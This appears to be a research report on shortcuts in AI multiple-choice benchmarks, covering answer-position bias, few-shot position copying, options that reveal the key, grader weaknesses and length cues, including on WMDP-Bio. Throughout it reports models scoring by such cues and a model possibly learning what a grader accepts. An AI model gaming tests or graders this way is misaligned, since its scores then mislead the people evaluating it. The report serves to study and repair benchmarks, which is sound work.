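For a biased model, inverse placement pushes the score from guessing below chance, although Jeong and colleagues present it as cancelling the bias. The two sides are equal only for a model with no preference, and a uniform shuffle already gives every model exactly 1/*n*. Suppose a model picks A, B, C and D 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The method then puts the key at A in 12% of items, at B in 16%, at C in 24% and at D in 48%. Guessing with those preferences would score 19.2%, while always answering D would score 48%. Another model, or the same model after some training, could exploit this new skew. For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which almost never picks B, nearly every key would end up at B.

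In a preliminary experiment by Jeong and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.0% on MMLU in the original order and 53.3% when every key was in a position it rarely chose. MMLU's keys are spread about evenly across positions, so the model's position habits gave it little net advantage in the original order. Most of the drop is therefore better understood as a penalty for those habits than as the removal of lucky guesses.

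| Method | Runs per four-option item | Score from always giving one letter |
|---|---|---|
| One random shuffle | 1 | 25% on average |
| Four rotations | 4 | exactly 25% |
| All orders | 24 | exactly 25% |
| Inverse placement | 1, plus thousands of null prompts per model | 12% to 48% in the example above |

Another option is to leave the items unchanged and correct the model's answers for position bias. PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, estimates a model's preference for each letter from about 5% of the test and removes that preference from its answers to the rest. Such corrections require the probability of each answer letter, as *Maya a1* (2026) points out, so they cannot be used with models that do not provide it.

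### How a perfectly balanced key can leak

If every letter is correct equally often, a test-taker can fill gaps with the letter that is rarest among the known answers, as on the SAT. On a 20-item test where each letter is correct five times, a test-taker who is sure of five As, five Bs, three Cs and two Ds can infer that the other five answers are two Cs and three Ds. Answering D on all five gets three right, while random guessing would get 1.25 on average. A test-taker who is sure of 19 answers can deduce the last one.

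With random placement, knowing some of the keys would not help a candidate guess the others, and D would be right a quarter of the time on average. Bar-Hillel and Attali estimate that a candidate could gain up to 16 points on the SAT by exploiting its balanced keys. In *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (2004), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali conclude that test makers should randomise keys instead of balancing them.

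The leak from exact balancing shrinks as a test grows. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, with each letter correct exactly 250 times, and a solver knows a random half of the answers. Choosing the letter that is rarest among the known answers for all the remaining items gains only one or two percentage points over chance. Balancing answers within small blocks of items makes the leak much larger.

For language models, exact balance is harmless when each item has its own prompt and the model keeps no memory between prompts. It could matter when one prompt contains a whole section of a test, or when an AI agent works through a file of questions and can look back at its answers. This is inferred from human exams rather than measured in models. Similarly, a model that sees all four rotations of an item in one prompt could rule out the positions it has already used, but putting each rotation in a separate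 prompt prevents this.

### Positions learned from training and from examples

A model can also learn during training where the correct answer tends to be, if developers always present the options in the dataset's order. *Maya a1* quotes a warning about this from the training code of the model it studies. That code shuffles options only if the user asks for it.

A model that saw a published test during training may also remember the answer letters. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) found in *ABCD* that many models did best on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, when the options were in their original order. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 58.5% in that order and averaged 41.7% when Nowak and colleagues moved all the correct answers to one position. They attribute such drops to reliance on position, but memorised answers could produce the same pattern.

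Solved examples at the start of a prompt are a more direct source of position clues. Nowak and colleagues built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions whose text and options are random words. The key is also chosen at random, so knowledge can't help. They put five solved examples before each question and moved all the keys, in both the examples and the test, to the same position. Averaged over the positions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 95.4% and the lowest of the 13 models scored 40.3%, compared with a chance level of 25%. In its written reasoning, GPT-OSS referred explicitly to the examples' answers.

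Such examples lowered scores in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, where the test questions did not have the same skew. In a generated benchmark, the examples and the test questions can share a skew by accident. If half of the correct answers are at B and the designer takes the examples from the same collection, the examples show a pattern that continues in the test.

Answer positions also affect scores on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model Nemotron-3-Nano scored 63.9% with the answer options in their original order and averaged about 89% when the correct answer was in the same position in all the examples and test questions.

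Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the letters with identical dashes and requiring the model to write the full text of its answer, which a small program matches to the closest option. In a timing test with one model, this added about 3% to the computing time. The method lowered the average score on NonsenseQA for all 13 models, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored 54.0%, since a model can copy the text of the third option without needing letters. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct position bias.

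Shuffling the test questions independently of the examples prevents a model from gaining by copying the examples' answer position, which then earns 25% on average, but the examples can still mislead the model. In experiments by Li and colleagues, five solved examples widened the gap between the best and worst position for Qwen3-1.7B from 15.3 to 56.9 points. The designer therefore has to shuffle the examples too, preferably afresh for each question, so that five correct answers that happen to share a letter do not mislead the model throughout the test.

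## What do the options reveal without the question, and does withholding them help?

Shuffling changes the correct option's position but not its content, so a test-taker may still recognise it by comparing the options. This can happen even when a program draws every option and none is carelessly worded.

In RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles that Zhang, Gao and colleagues published in 2019, the options alone can reveal the answer. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of drawings with the last one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing drawing from eight options. The program that generates the puzzles makes each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct drawing, such as shape, size or colour. If the correct drawing is a large grey triangle, the wrong options might be three other large grey shapes, two grey triangles of other sizes and two large triangles of other colours. Six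 of the eight options are then large, six are grey and five are triangles. Only the correct drawing has all three majority values, so a test-taker can find it without the grid by choosing the most common value of each attribute.

In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) built a corrected version, I-RAVEN. Their program copies the key with one attribute changed, say a square instead of a triangle. It then copies both drawings with a second attribute changed, and all four with a third. The eight options cover every combination of triangle or square, large or small, and grey or black. Each value appears in exactly four options, so a vote on any attribute is a tie.

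They trained CoPINet, a network designed to contrast the options with one another, on both versions. Chance is 12.5%.

| What CoPINet sees | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| Grid and options | 91.4% | 46.1% |

On RAVEN, the network scored slightly higher without the grid than with it. On I-RAVEN, it scored close to chance without the grid, and its score with the grid was half what it had been on RAVEN. I-RAVEN makes the options symmetrical, but it does not control label priors. If grey drawings were correct more often than black ones, for instance, choosing a grey one would still help.

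### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a similar flaw, although people wrote its options. Each question had one correct answer and several wrong ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. The options were originally reference answers for grading free replies, where it is useful to have the same mistake in several wordings.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Turner and Kurzeja showed that the options alone can reveal the answer. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. The wrong options are that you fall in (worded two ways), drown, die or fall in love with yourself, so the correct option, that nothing happens, is the odd one out.

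In January 2025, Turner and Kurzeja reported that picking the odd one out scored 73% on 256 questions, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Their second rule eliminates any option that, if true, would make another option true. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" cannot be the only correct answer if "water can be turned into wine" is also an option. In theory, using whichever rule leaves fewer options and guessing among those would score 79.6%. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when told to apply the rules with the question hidden.

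They later corrected a logical error in the elimination rule. They now estimate that the rule alone settles at least 25% of the questions, down from 38.2%, and warn that the 79.6% may be slightly too high.

In response, TruthfulQA added the two-option version described earlier, with wrong answers picked by hand. With only two options, neither can be the odd one out. TruthfulQA also argued that models had probably not been using the trick when they answered without solved examples, because nearly all models scored higher on the two-option version. A model that exploited the extra options should have done better on the original.

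This is good evidence against heavy use of the trick, but not against moderate use. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 80% with two options and about 69% on the original version. If the trick let it get 45% of the unknown answers right instead of 22.4%, its score on the original version would rise to 78%, which is nine points too high but still below its two-option score.

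### What a trained model finds in the options

In July 2025, Chandak and colleagues reported that a model could reach 83% on the two-option version without seeing the questions. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, using a benchmark's own training data where it existed and otherwise a random half of the test.

The table gives their results for several benchmarks. The last column was calculated for this report from their scores, using the chance correction from the discussion of answer frequencies, so 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

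| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |

The task in HellaSwag is to choose which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday event. GoldenSwag is a subset that other researchers selected to reduce HellaSwag's problems, including guessable answers. Prompted models guessed less accurately on GoldenSwag than on the full set, but the trained model guessed even more accurately.

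Prompted and fitted probes also give different results for MMLU-Pro. The fitted probe shows more leakage in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU. Raman and colleagues used the same correction for chance but only prompted their models. Nearly all the models without extended reasoning, and many of the reasoning models, were less able to exploit MMLU-Pro than MMLU. The two results are compatible if MMLU-Pro contains patterns that a model has not already learned but can learn from examples. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options alone before training and 41% after.

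A low score from one fitted probe does not show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. Chandak's team also trained DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, which did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, MMLU and HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which have ten options, it failed to learn even the training items. A researcher who had used only DeBERTa might have concluded that those two benchmarks had no shortcuts.

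A high score without the question can partly reflect knowledge rather than shortcuts in the sense used here. Many TruthfulQA options are complete statements, and a model that knows that water cannot be turned into wine can recognise the true one without the question. Six surface features of the wording are enough to score 68.9%, but some of the remaining 14 points could come from knowledge. Chandak and colleagues do not try to separate the effects of wording and knowledge. They object that choosing between statements is a different task from producing an answer, whatever the choice is based on.

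### Why distractors written by models stand out

HellaSwag combines correct endings written by people with wrong endings written by a model, so anyone who can tell the two kinds of writing apart can pick the correct ending. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, suggest this is why it was the easiest of their three benchmarks to answer from the options alone. Llama 2 70B scored 58.5% on it this way with only a few solved examples and no training.

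Balepur and colleagues also had models judge each option separately as true or false, then converted the results into a comparable score. On ARC, a test of school science, and on MMLU, models did better when they could compare all four options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models did better when they judged the endings one at a time, as one would expect if a model-written ending is recognisable by itself.

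In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), several language models wrote new distractors for existing questions. These distractors were generally similar across models but unlike the ones people had written, so using a second model to write some of the distractors would add less variety than one might hope.

MMLU-Pro's options have mixed origins, because GPT-4 Turbo added distractors to questions that already had four options. In a ten-option item, a test-taker who could perfectly recognise the six additions would score 25% by guessing among the other four, instead of 10%. If those four gave away the answer as much as MMLU's options do, the score would be 39%, close to the 41% that Chandak's team measured. This is only a calculation, and the two benchmarks also differ in their questions, but it shows how much recognising the added options could raise scores.

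Balepur and colleagues advise designers to produce all the options in the same way. That removes the difference in origin, but a model that writes all the options may still write correct and incorrect ones differently. YourBench is a tool that has a language model write both questions and options from a document. Chandak's probe scored 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU, compared with 39% on MMLU itself.

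Ovcharov tried two ways of replacing the distractors in the Ukrainian judges' exam. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new ones and a second model checked that they were wrong. On 113 items, Sonnet's blind score was 38.1% with the new distractors and 27.4% with the originals. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that Sonnet recognises its own writing. A designer can still easily avoid the risk by not testing a model on distractors written by a model from the same family.

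In the second, a program used correct answers to other questions as distractors, choosing ones that matched the key in type and length, so each distractor was a real statement of law. Sonnet's blind score on 197 items fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. The program had chosen distractors similar to the question, which made them similar to each other and left the key as the odd one out. Choosing distractors similar to the key produced the opposite pattern, much as in RAVEN, and Ovcharov found no rule that brought the score to chance.

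Ovcharov considers a score of 16.8% as exploitable as one of 38.6%, because a test-taker can avoid the options Sonnet picks. With four options, however, discarding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three would score only (1 − 0.168)/3, or 27.7%, compared with 25% by chance. The greater risk is a model that learns to look for the odd one out directly.

### Working out the missing question

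A model may also infer the missing question, as in the soda can example. In the 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues tested this by having models write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as choosing directly from the options.

The researchers then examined 43 ARC items for which Llama 2 had chosen the correct option and written a question that the options could answer. Its question had the same meaning as the original in only 42% of these cases, so reconstructing the original question cannot account for all the correct answers chosen without it. Memorisation did not seem to account for them either. When the models saw a question with four empty options, or with the correct answer repeated four times, they hardly ever picked the right letter more often than they would have by always guessing the same letter.

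*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the blind test with 12 newer models, whose written reasoning shows how they might have arrived at their answers. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions. Reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the question hidden, compared with 25 when it was visible.

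The researchers sorted 180 of the models' explanations by strategy. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it picked the correct answer and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. This gap is partly unavoidable, because a model that has worked out the right question will usually answer it correctly.

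A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks on this. In one, they planted cues in the options, and the models mentioned those cues in their reasoning. They treat the explanations as suggestive rather than conclusive evidence.

Such explanations can still help a designer repair an item. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced it with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong. This is a single example, and a trained model might still find another cue after one is removed.

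A designer can also write options that contain nothing to recognise, as in a Swiss law test whose options only refer to numbered statements in the question. Otherwise, the designer can show the options later or not at all.

### Showing the options late

Options help a model even when it has the question. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. The answer is 0, the only one of the ten options without a unit. Without the options, Gemma 3 27B left out the gas's surroundings and answered 2.89 J/K. With the options, it could have detected a mistake because 2.89 J/K was not among them.

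Raman and colleagues measured this kind of help by varying when models saw the options. Most models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they gave free-text answers. Choosing the option nearest to their own result does not explain much of this gap, since reasoning models did that on only about 23% of the items they got right only with the options. Some of the gap may come from grading, because a program checked the free-text answers by strict rules and could reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

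When models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to pick one immediately, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they answered without options. This order is hard to enforce on models that always reason before replying, because they can reason again once the options appear.

Agents that search for evidence may also use the options to decide what to look for. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested three agents on six video benchmarks. They recorded each agent's search without options, then showed the agent the options for its final choice. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the score was within 3.4 points of the score with options available from the start. The options therefore helped the agents mainly in choosing an answer and hardly at all in searching the video.

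Hiding the options during the search makes the agent find its evidence without them, but the agent can still recognise the correct option when it sees them at the end. On EgoSchema, one of the six benchmarks, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 47.6% with the question and options but no video, where chance is 20%. An agent that learned nothing from the video could use the same cues in the question and options to make its final choice.

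Evaluations can also keep the options but sometimes remove the correct answer. In the blind part of their study, Raman's team replaced one option in each item with "No other option is correct" and made this the correct answer at the rate expected by chance. Reasoning models' lead over other models shrank from 12.6 to 5.3 points. But the reasoning models chose the new option 55.8% of the time, often because they suspected a trick question, so part of the change reflects a new bias rather than the loss of a cue.

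### Grading free answers against a reference

Withholding the options removes every cue they contain. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend formats in which models construct and explain their answers, partly because this is closer to how people use models. These answers are difficult to grade because a correct answer can take many forms.

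In *answer matching*, the model receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second model, given the question, then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer. This is usually easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model does not have to solve the problem itself.

Chandak and colleagues compared several grading methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, where a program can check free answers by fixed rules. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by luck:

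$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1 - m)^2$$

Here P_o is the share of replies on which the two methods agree, and *m* is the share marked correct, averaged over both methods. For example, if both mark 70% of the replies correct, they would agree on 58% by chance. If they agree on 90%, π is (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.76.

| Method | Scott's π on MATH |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
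| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option to which the model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

The comparison somewhat favours answer matching, because the matcher grades the same replies as the program does, while in multiple choice the model has to answer again in another format. Even two free-form attempts at the same problem would sometimes disagree. But this variation should produce errors in both directions, and in 85% of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model was right only with the options. Lucky guesses and help from the options would both produce this imbalance.

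The table also shows that a method can give a plausible average accuracy and still be wrong about individual problems. Judging each option separately put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the figure of about 52% from answer matching, but it often disagreed with the program about which problems the model had solved.

Chandak's team had people grade four models' replies to questions with ordinary-language answers from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models that matched replies to reference answers agreed with a human grader about as well as another person did. Matching cost no more than multiple choice because models wrote longer replies when given options.

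Changing the format also changed the ranking of the 17 models compared. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), however, six chatbots kept the same order with and without options, whichever grader was used. That test had only 150 questions, all from a single day, and a group of six models is likely to have fewer with similar scores that could swap places than a group of 17. A designer cannot assume either result for a new benchmark.

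### What answer matching leaves unsolved

Without their options, many multiple-choice questions do not make sense, and others have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that were specific and had a single answer, which removed more than half of the data. Law, psychology and history lost more questions than subjects with numerical answers did, so the remaining test measured a different mix of knowledge.

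EgoSchema shows what can happen without such a selection. Piercy and colleagues graded the same free replies from Gemini 3.6 Flash in three ways:

| How the answer was scored | EgoSchema |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 80.6% |
| Free reply, matched to the nearest option | 73.9% |
| Free reply, graded by GPT-5.4 mini | 30.2% |
| Free reply, graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% |

The graders compared each reply with the correct option's text, and only replies rated at least "mostly correct" counted. Many replies were evidently closer to the correct option than to any other but left out too much of its detail to pass. Matching each reply to the nearest option accepts more replies, but it brings back some of the advantage of multiple choice, because a vague or partly wrong reply can still be nearest to the correct option.

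The choice of grader matters on other benchmarks too. Across the study, it changed the average rating of the same replies by up to 14.7 points out of 100. Multiple-choice tests can also have grading problems. On one benchmark, a model scored 17.3% with the official scoring program and 50.8% with a more flexible one, mainly because the model had put its answer letters in brackets.

Even a grader with a reference answer makes mistakes. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), several such graders each marked 302 to 330 of 384 replies and left the rest undecided. Their error rates on the marked replies, averaged over correct and incorrect replies, were 5.2% to 8.2%. Errors of this size matter little when models' scores are far apart, but could decide the order of two models that differ by a few points. They could also favour a model that has learned what the grader accepts,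 for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only with the matcher would look suspicious.

Finally, a model can still guess when it has to write its own answer. A yes-or-no question implies its two options even if they aren't listed, and always answering "2" to VSI-Bench's counting questions works just as well without a list of numbers to choose from. Withholding the options removes the cues they contain, but the designer still has to control how often each answer is correct.

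## How do length and wording mark the correct answer?

Some tests have to show the model an answer because the task is to judge it. In the question-answering part of *HaluEval* (2023), a model reads a question and one candidate answer, then decides whether the answer is a *hallucination*, a fluent but false statement. The 10,000 false answers, written by a language model, average 11.2 words, while the true answers average 2.3. A rule that labels answers longer than 27 characters false and the rest true is right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5, which could also read the question, was right 62.6% of the time. Similar length rules beat GPT-3.5 on the other two parts of the test, scoring 82.6% against 72.4% on dialogues and 67.4% against 58.5% on summaries.

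The cut-off was chosen to fit the same 20,000 answers it was tested on, which can inflate its accuracy, but a single threshold can overfit that many answers only slightly. Namjoo and colleagues got a similar result on held-out data. Their classifier labelled 94.4% of the answers correctly using six surface features, but only 54.2% after they removed word count, average word length and a measure of repetition.

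Later benchmarks can inherit such a flaw. HaluBench copies 10,000 of its 14,900 items verbatim from HaluEval, and a classifier using the six features reaches an AUC of 0.971 on those items. The *AUC* is the probability that a classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test-taker who used length to score 93.3% on the copied items and guessed at 50% on the rest would score about 79% overall.

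In MedHallu, a medical test, a model again wrote only the false answers. The AUC is 0.821 with all six features and 0.710 with word count alone, so matching the answers' lengths would probably remove only part of the leak.

### When wrong answers really are longer

Length can be linked to error for reasons other than how a benchmark was built. In *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from three existing datasets, and another model judged the answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer, possibly because a model adds detail to keep a false answer coherent, and one mistake leads to others.

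The researchers then compared simple length measures with methods designed to detect hallucinations. Semantic entropy measures how much ten answers to the same question differ in meaning, and Eigenscore compares the model's internal activations across those ten answers. The table gives the average AUC over the three datasets.

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
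| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The length measures perform nearly as well as the elaborate methods, and sometimes better. Eigenscore correlates strongly with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), so it may add little information beyond a word count.

Automatic grading can strengthen the link. Many studies of hallucination count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, is at least 0.3. If an answer of *n* words contains all *r* words of the reference in order, its score is

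$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2r}{r + n}$$

which is below 0.3 whenever the answer is more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. With a two-word reference, a correct answer of 12 words therefore counts as a hallucination. A detector that follows length will look good against such labels. Eigenscore's average AUC for Mistral was 0.817 with ROUGE labels and 0.656 with a model as judge. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which adds no information, the AUC on one dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

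### Six features of the wording

In TruthfulQA, length matters much less than wording. True answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6, yet Namjoo and colleagues could still tell many of them apart using six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it uses hedges such as "may" or "usually", its word count, its average word length and the share of its words that are distinct. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, uses these features to estimate whether the answer is true.

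They divided the questions into five parts, fitted the classifier on four and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this until every part had been used for scoring. They kept both answers to a question in the same part because otherwise the classifier could have been scored on a false answer after learning from its true counterpart, which is often nearly the same sentence.

On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, judging answers one at a time gave an accuracy of 68.9% and an AUC of 0.715. A test-taker who sees both answers can pick the one with the higher estimated chance of being correct. This would succeed about 71.5% of the time if the two answers to a question differ as much as a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one.

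Negations provide most of the information about which answer is true. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Choosing the answer that contains "nothing" and guessing on the other 729 questions would score 53.9%. Without the two negation features, the classifier's accuracy falls to 58.2%.

A denial is often the right reply to a question about a misconception, but a test-taker who does not know which beliefs are false can still earn points by choosing the denial. A designer could also include more misconceptions that are themselves denials. For example, many people believe that a goldfish cannot remember anything for more than a few seconds, but it can.

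The cue also affects classifiers trained on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine, each using a language model's internal representation of the answers. All nine scored above 50% on 131 naturally written pairs. Five scored below 50%, the lowest 26.7%, on 131 new pairs with the usual style reversed, so that the true answer was a short positive statement and the false one contained negations and a hedge. The classifiers had apparently learned partly to recognise denials, but some of the reversed sentences are awkward, which may have made them harder to judge.

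The same six features give very different results on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 62.2% | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 55.8% | 0.591 |
| FEVER | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| OpenBookQA | 75.0% | 0.542 |
| PIQA | 50.2% | 0.509 |

Accuracy alone can be misleading on OpenBookQA. Each question has three incorrect options out of four, so a classifier that labels every option as incorrect is 75% accurate. Its AUC is close to 0.5 because the features hardly separate correct options from incorrect ones.

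A low AUC rules out only the patterns that these six features can express. The task in SNLI is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers trained models on the second sentence alone and reached about 67% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing, yet the six features give only a weak signal on the same sentences.

### Whether models follow the length cue

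A cue in the answers raises a model's score only if the model follows it. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested this with models that accept images. The questions ask which of four descriptions fits a photograph of a bird, dog, aircraft, car or dish. GPT-4o wrote a long version of each description and another about half as long. The researchers combined these versions in four ways to produce 5,976 questions. The table shows the accuracy on birds when the descriptions did not name the species, where chance is 25%.

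| Model | All options long | All options short | Only the key short | Only the key long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 66.0% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4o scored 47.7 points higher when the correct answer was the only long option than when it was the only short one. The gap was 25.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model that scored 93.4% in the first case and 26.6% in the second.

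Models rely more on length when they have less other information. GPT-4o's gap shrank to 15.5 points when the descriptions named the species, while Qwen's grew to 72 points when the photographs were blurred. With blurred photographs, Qwen scored 83.7% when only the correct answer was long and 11.7%, well below chance, when only the correct answer was short.

The long descriptions also mention more features of the bird, so the experiment does not fully isolate length. Atabuzzaman and colleagues note that GPT-4o's scores with all options long and all options short differ by only 8.3 points. This shows that the amount of detail has little effect when every option has the same amount, but a model might still prefer the most detailed of four descriptions. The experiment therefore shows a preference for options that are both longer and more detailed. A test-taker would need that same preference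 to exploit most length cues.

Mixing the two unequal-length conditions in equal numbers would still not make a good benchmark. The correct answer is always the only option of its length, so a model trained on these questions could score 100% by picking the option whose length differs from the rest.

Adjusting the model's choices for length does not replace correcting the items, because the adjustment cannot distinguish a correct long option from an incorrect one. Dividing the log-probability of each option by its length raised Qwen's score from 26.6% to 41.9% when the correct option was short, but lowered it from 93.4% to 85.8% when the correct option was long.

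### A safety test with longer correct answers

Length cues can also distort a test on which developers want a low score. Developers use WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of biology knowledge related to biological weapons, to check that a model lacks such knowledge. A model that guesses well from answer length can therefore appear more dangerous than it is.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42%, perhaps because it measures length or handles ties differently. It also reports that options such as "all of the above" are correct most of the time. Gemma 2B, a small model, answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options, and for 39 of these it did so even with the question hidden.

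O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data leaves a model ignorant of the subject. To reduce the effect of guessing, they showed three other models the options without the questions. These models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they could evidently guess many of the same answers from the options alone. The table shows how O'Brien's own models did on the 405 questions and the remaining 868.

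| Training data | All questions | 405 guessable | 868 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strongly filtered model scores about 15 points above chance on the full test and 10 points above chance on the 868 questions. On both sets, strong filtering removes nearly half of the unfiltered model's score above chance. The guessable questions make every model look more knowledgeable, but they hardly change the estimate of the strong filter's relative effect.

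The strong filter lowered scores most on the guessable questions, by 24 points. Removing biology documents should not make a model worse at spotting the longest option, so scores on these questions probably depend partly on knowledge of biology. A model that knows the subject can recognise a true statement among the options or work out the missing question.

O'Brien and colleagues also scored each option separately, so that a model could not compare them. They used 1,076 questions that still made sense with the options separated, and adjusted for length because every extra word lowers the probability of a sentence. The filtered models did no better than chance. Some of the 10 points that remained on the 868 questions may therefore come from comparing options. However, a test without visible options is also harder for a model that does know the answer.

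*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed knowledge from a model and then tried to restore it. On WMDP's companion test about hacking, accuracy rose on 21 of 28 questions after the attempt. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 questions and in one of the other seven, which is suggestive but could be chance with so few questions. Some correct answers could also be guessed from their wording. One question asks what the "max_len" setting of a testing program does, and the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. A probe given only the options would miss this cue, because it depends on the question.

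### FormationEval and its two defences

Keys can still be longer than distractors when one model writes both, as Balepur and colleagues advise. For *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (Ermilov, 2026), GPT-5.2 wrote 505 questions with all their options. The key was longer than every distractor in over 55% of them, compared with 25% expected by chance. The instructions asked for options of balanced length, but the key was the longest option in two of the three examples in an early version.

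Ermilov lengthened 136 distractors, which reduced the share to 43.2%. Keys still average 86.6 characters, while distractors went from 69.8 to 74.0.

The wording also needed repair. "Always" appeared in 49 distractors and no keys, so Ermilov replaced it with words such as "invariably" and "necessarily". These also appear only in distractors, so a test-taker can still rule out any option with an absolute word. "May" appeared in 13 keys and no distractors, so Ermilov added it to 13 distractors. An option with "may" is now correct half of the time. In a four-option test, "may" would have to appear in 39 distractors to lower that to a quarter, the rate for an uninformative word.

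A test-taker who picks the longest option scores at least 43.2%, or 18 points above chance. Ermilov gives two reasons why the remaining length cue should matter little, one being that choosing the longest option now fails more often than it succeeds. That is true, but the right comparison is with random guessing, which fails 75% of the time.

The other reason is that every model faces the same cue, so comparisons between models should remain valid. But a model benefits only on questions it cannot otherwise answer. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and chooses the longest option for the rest, its expected gain over random guessing is

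$$(1-k)(0.432 - 0.25)$$

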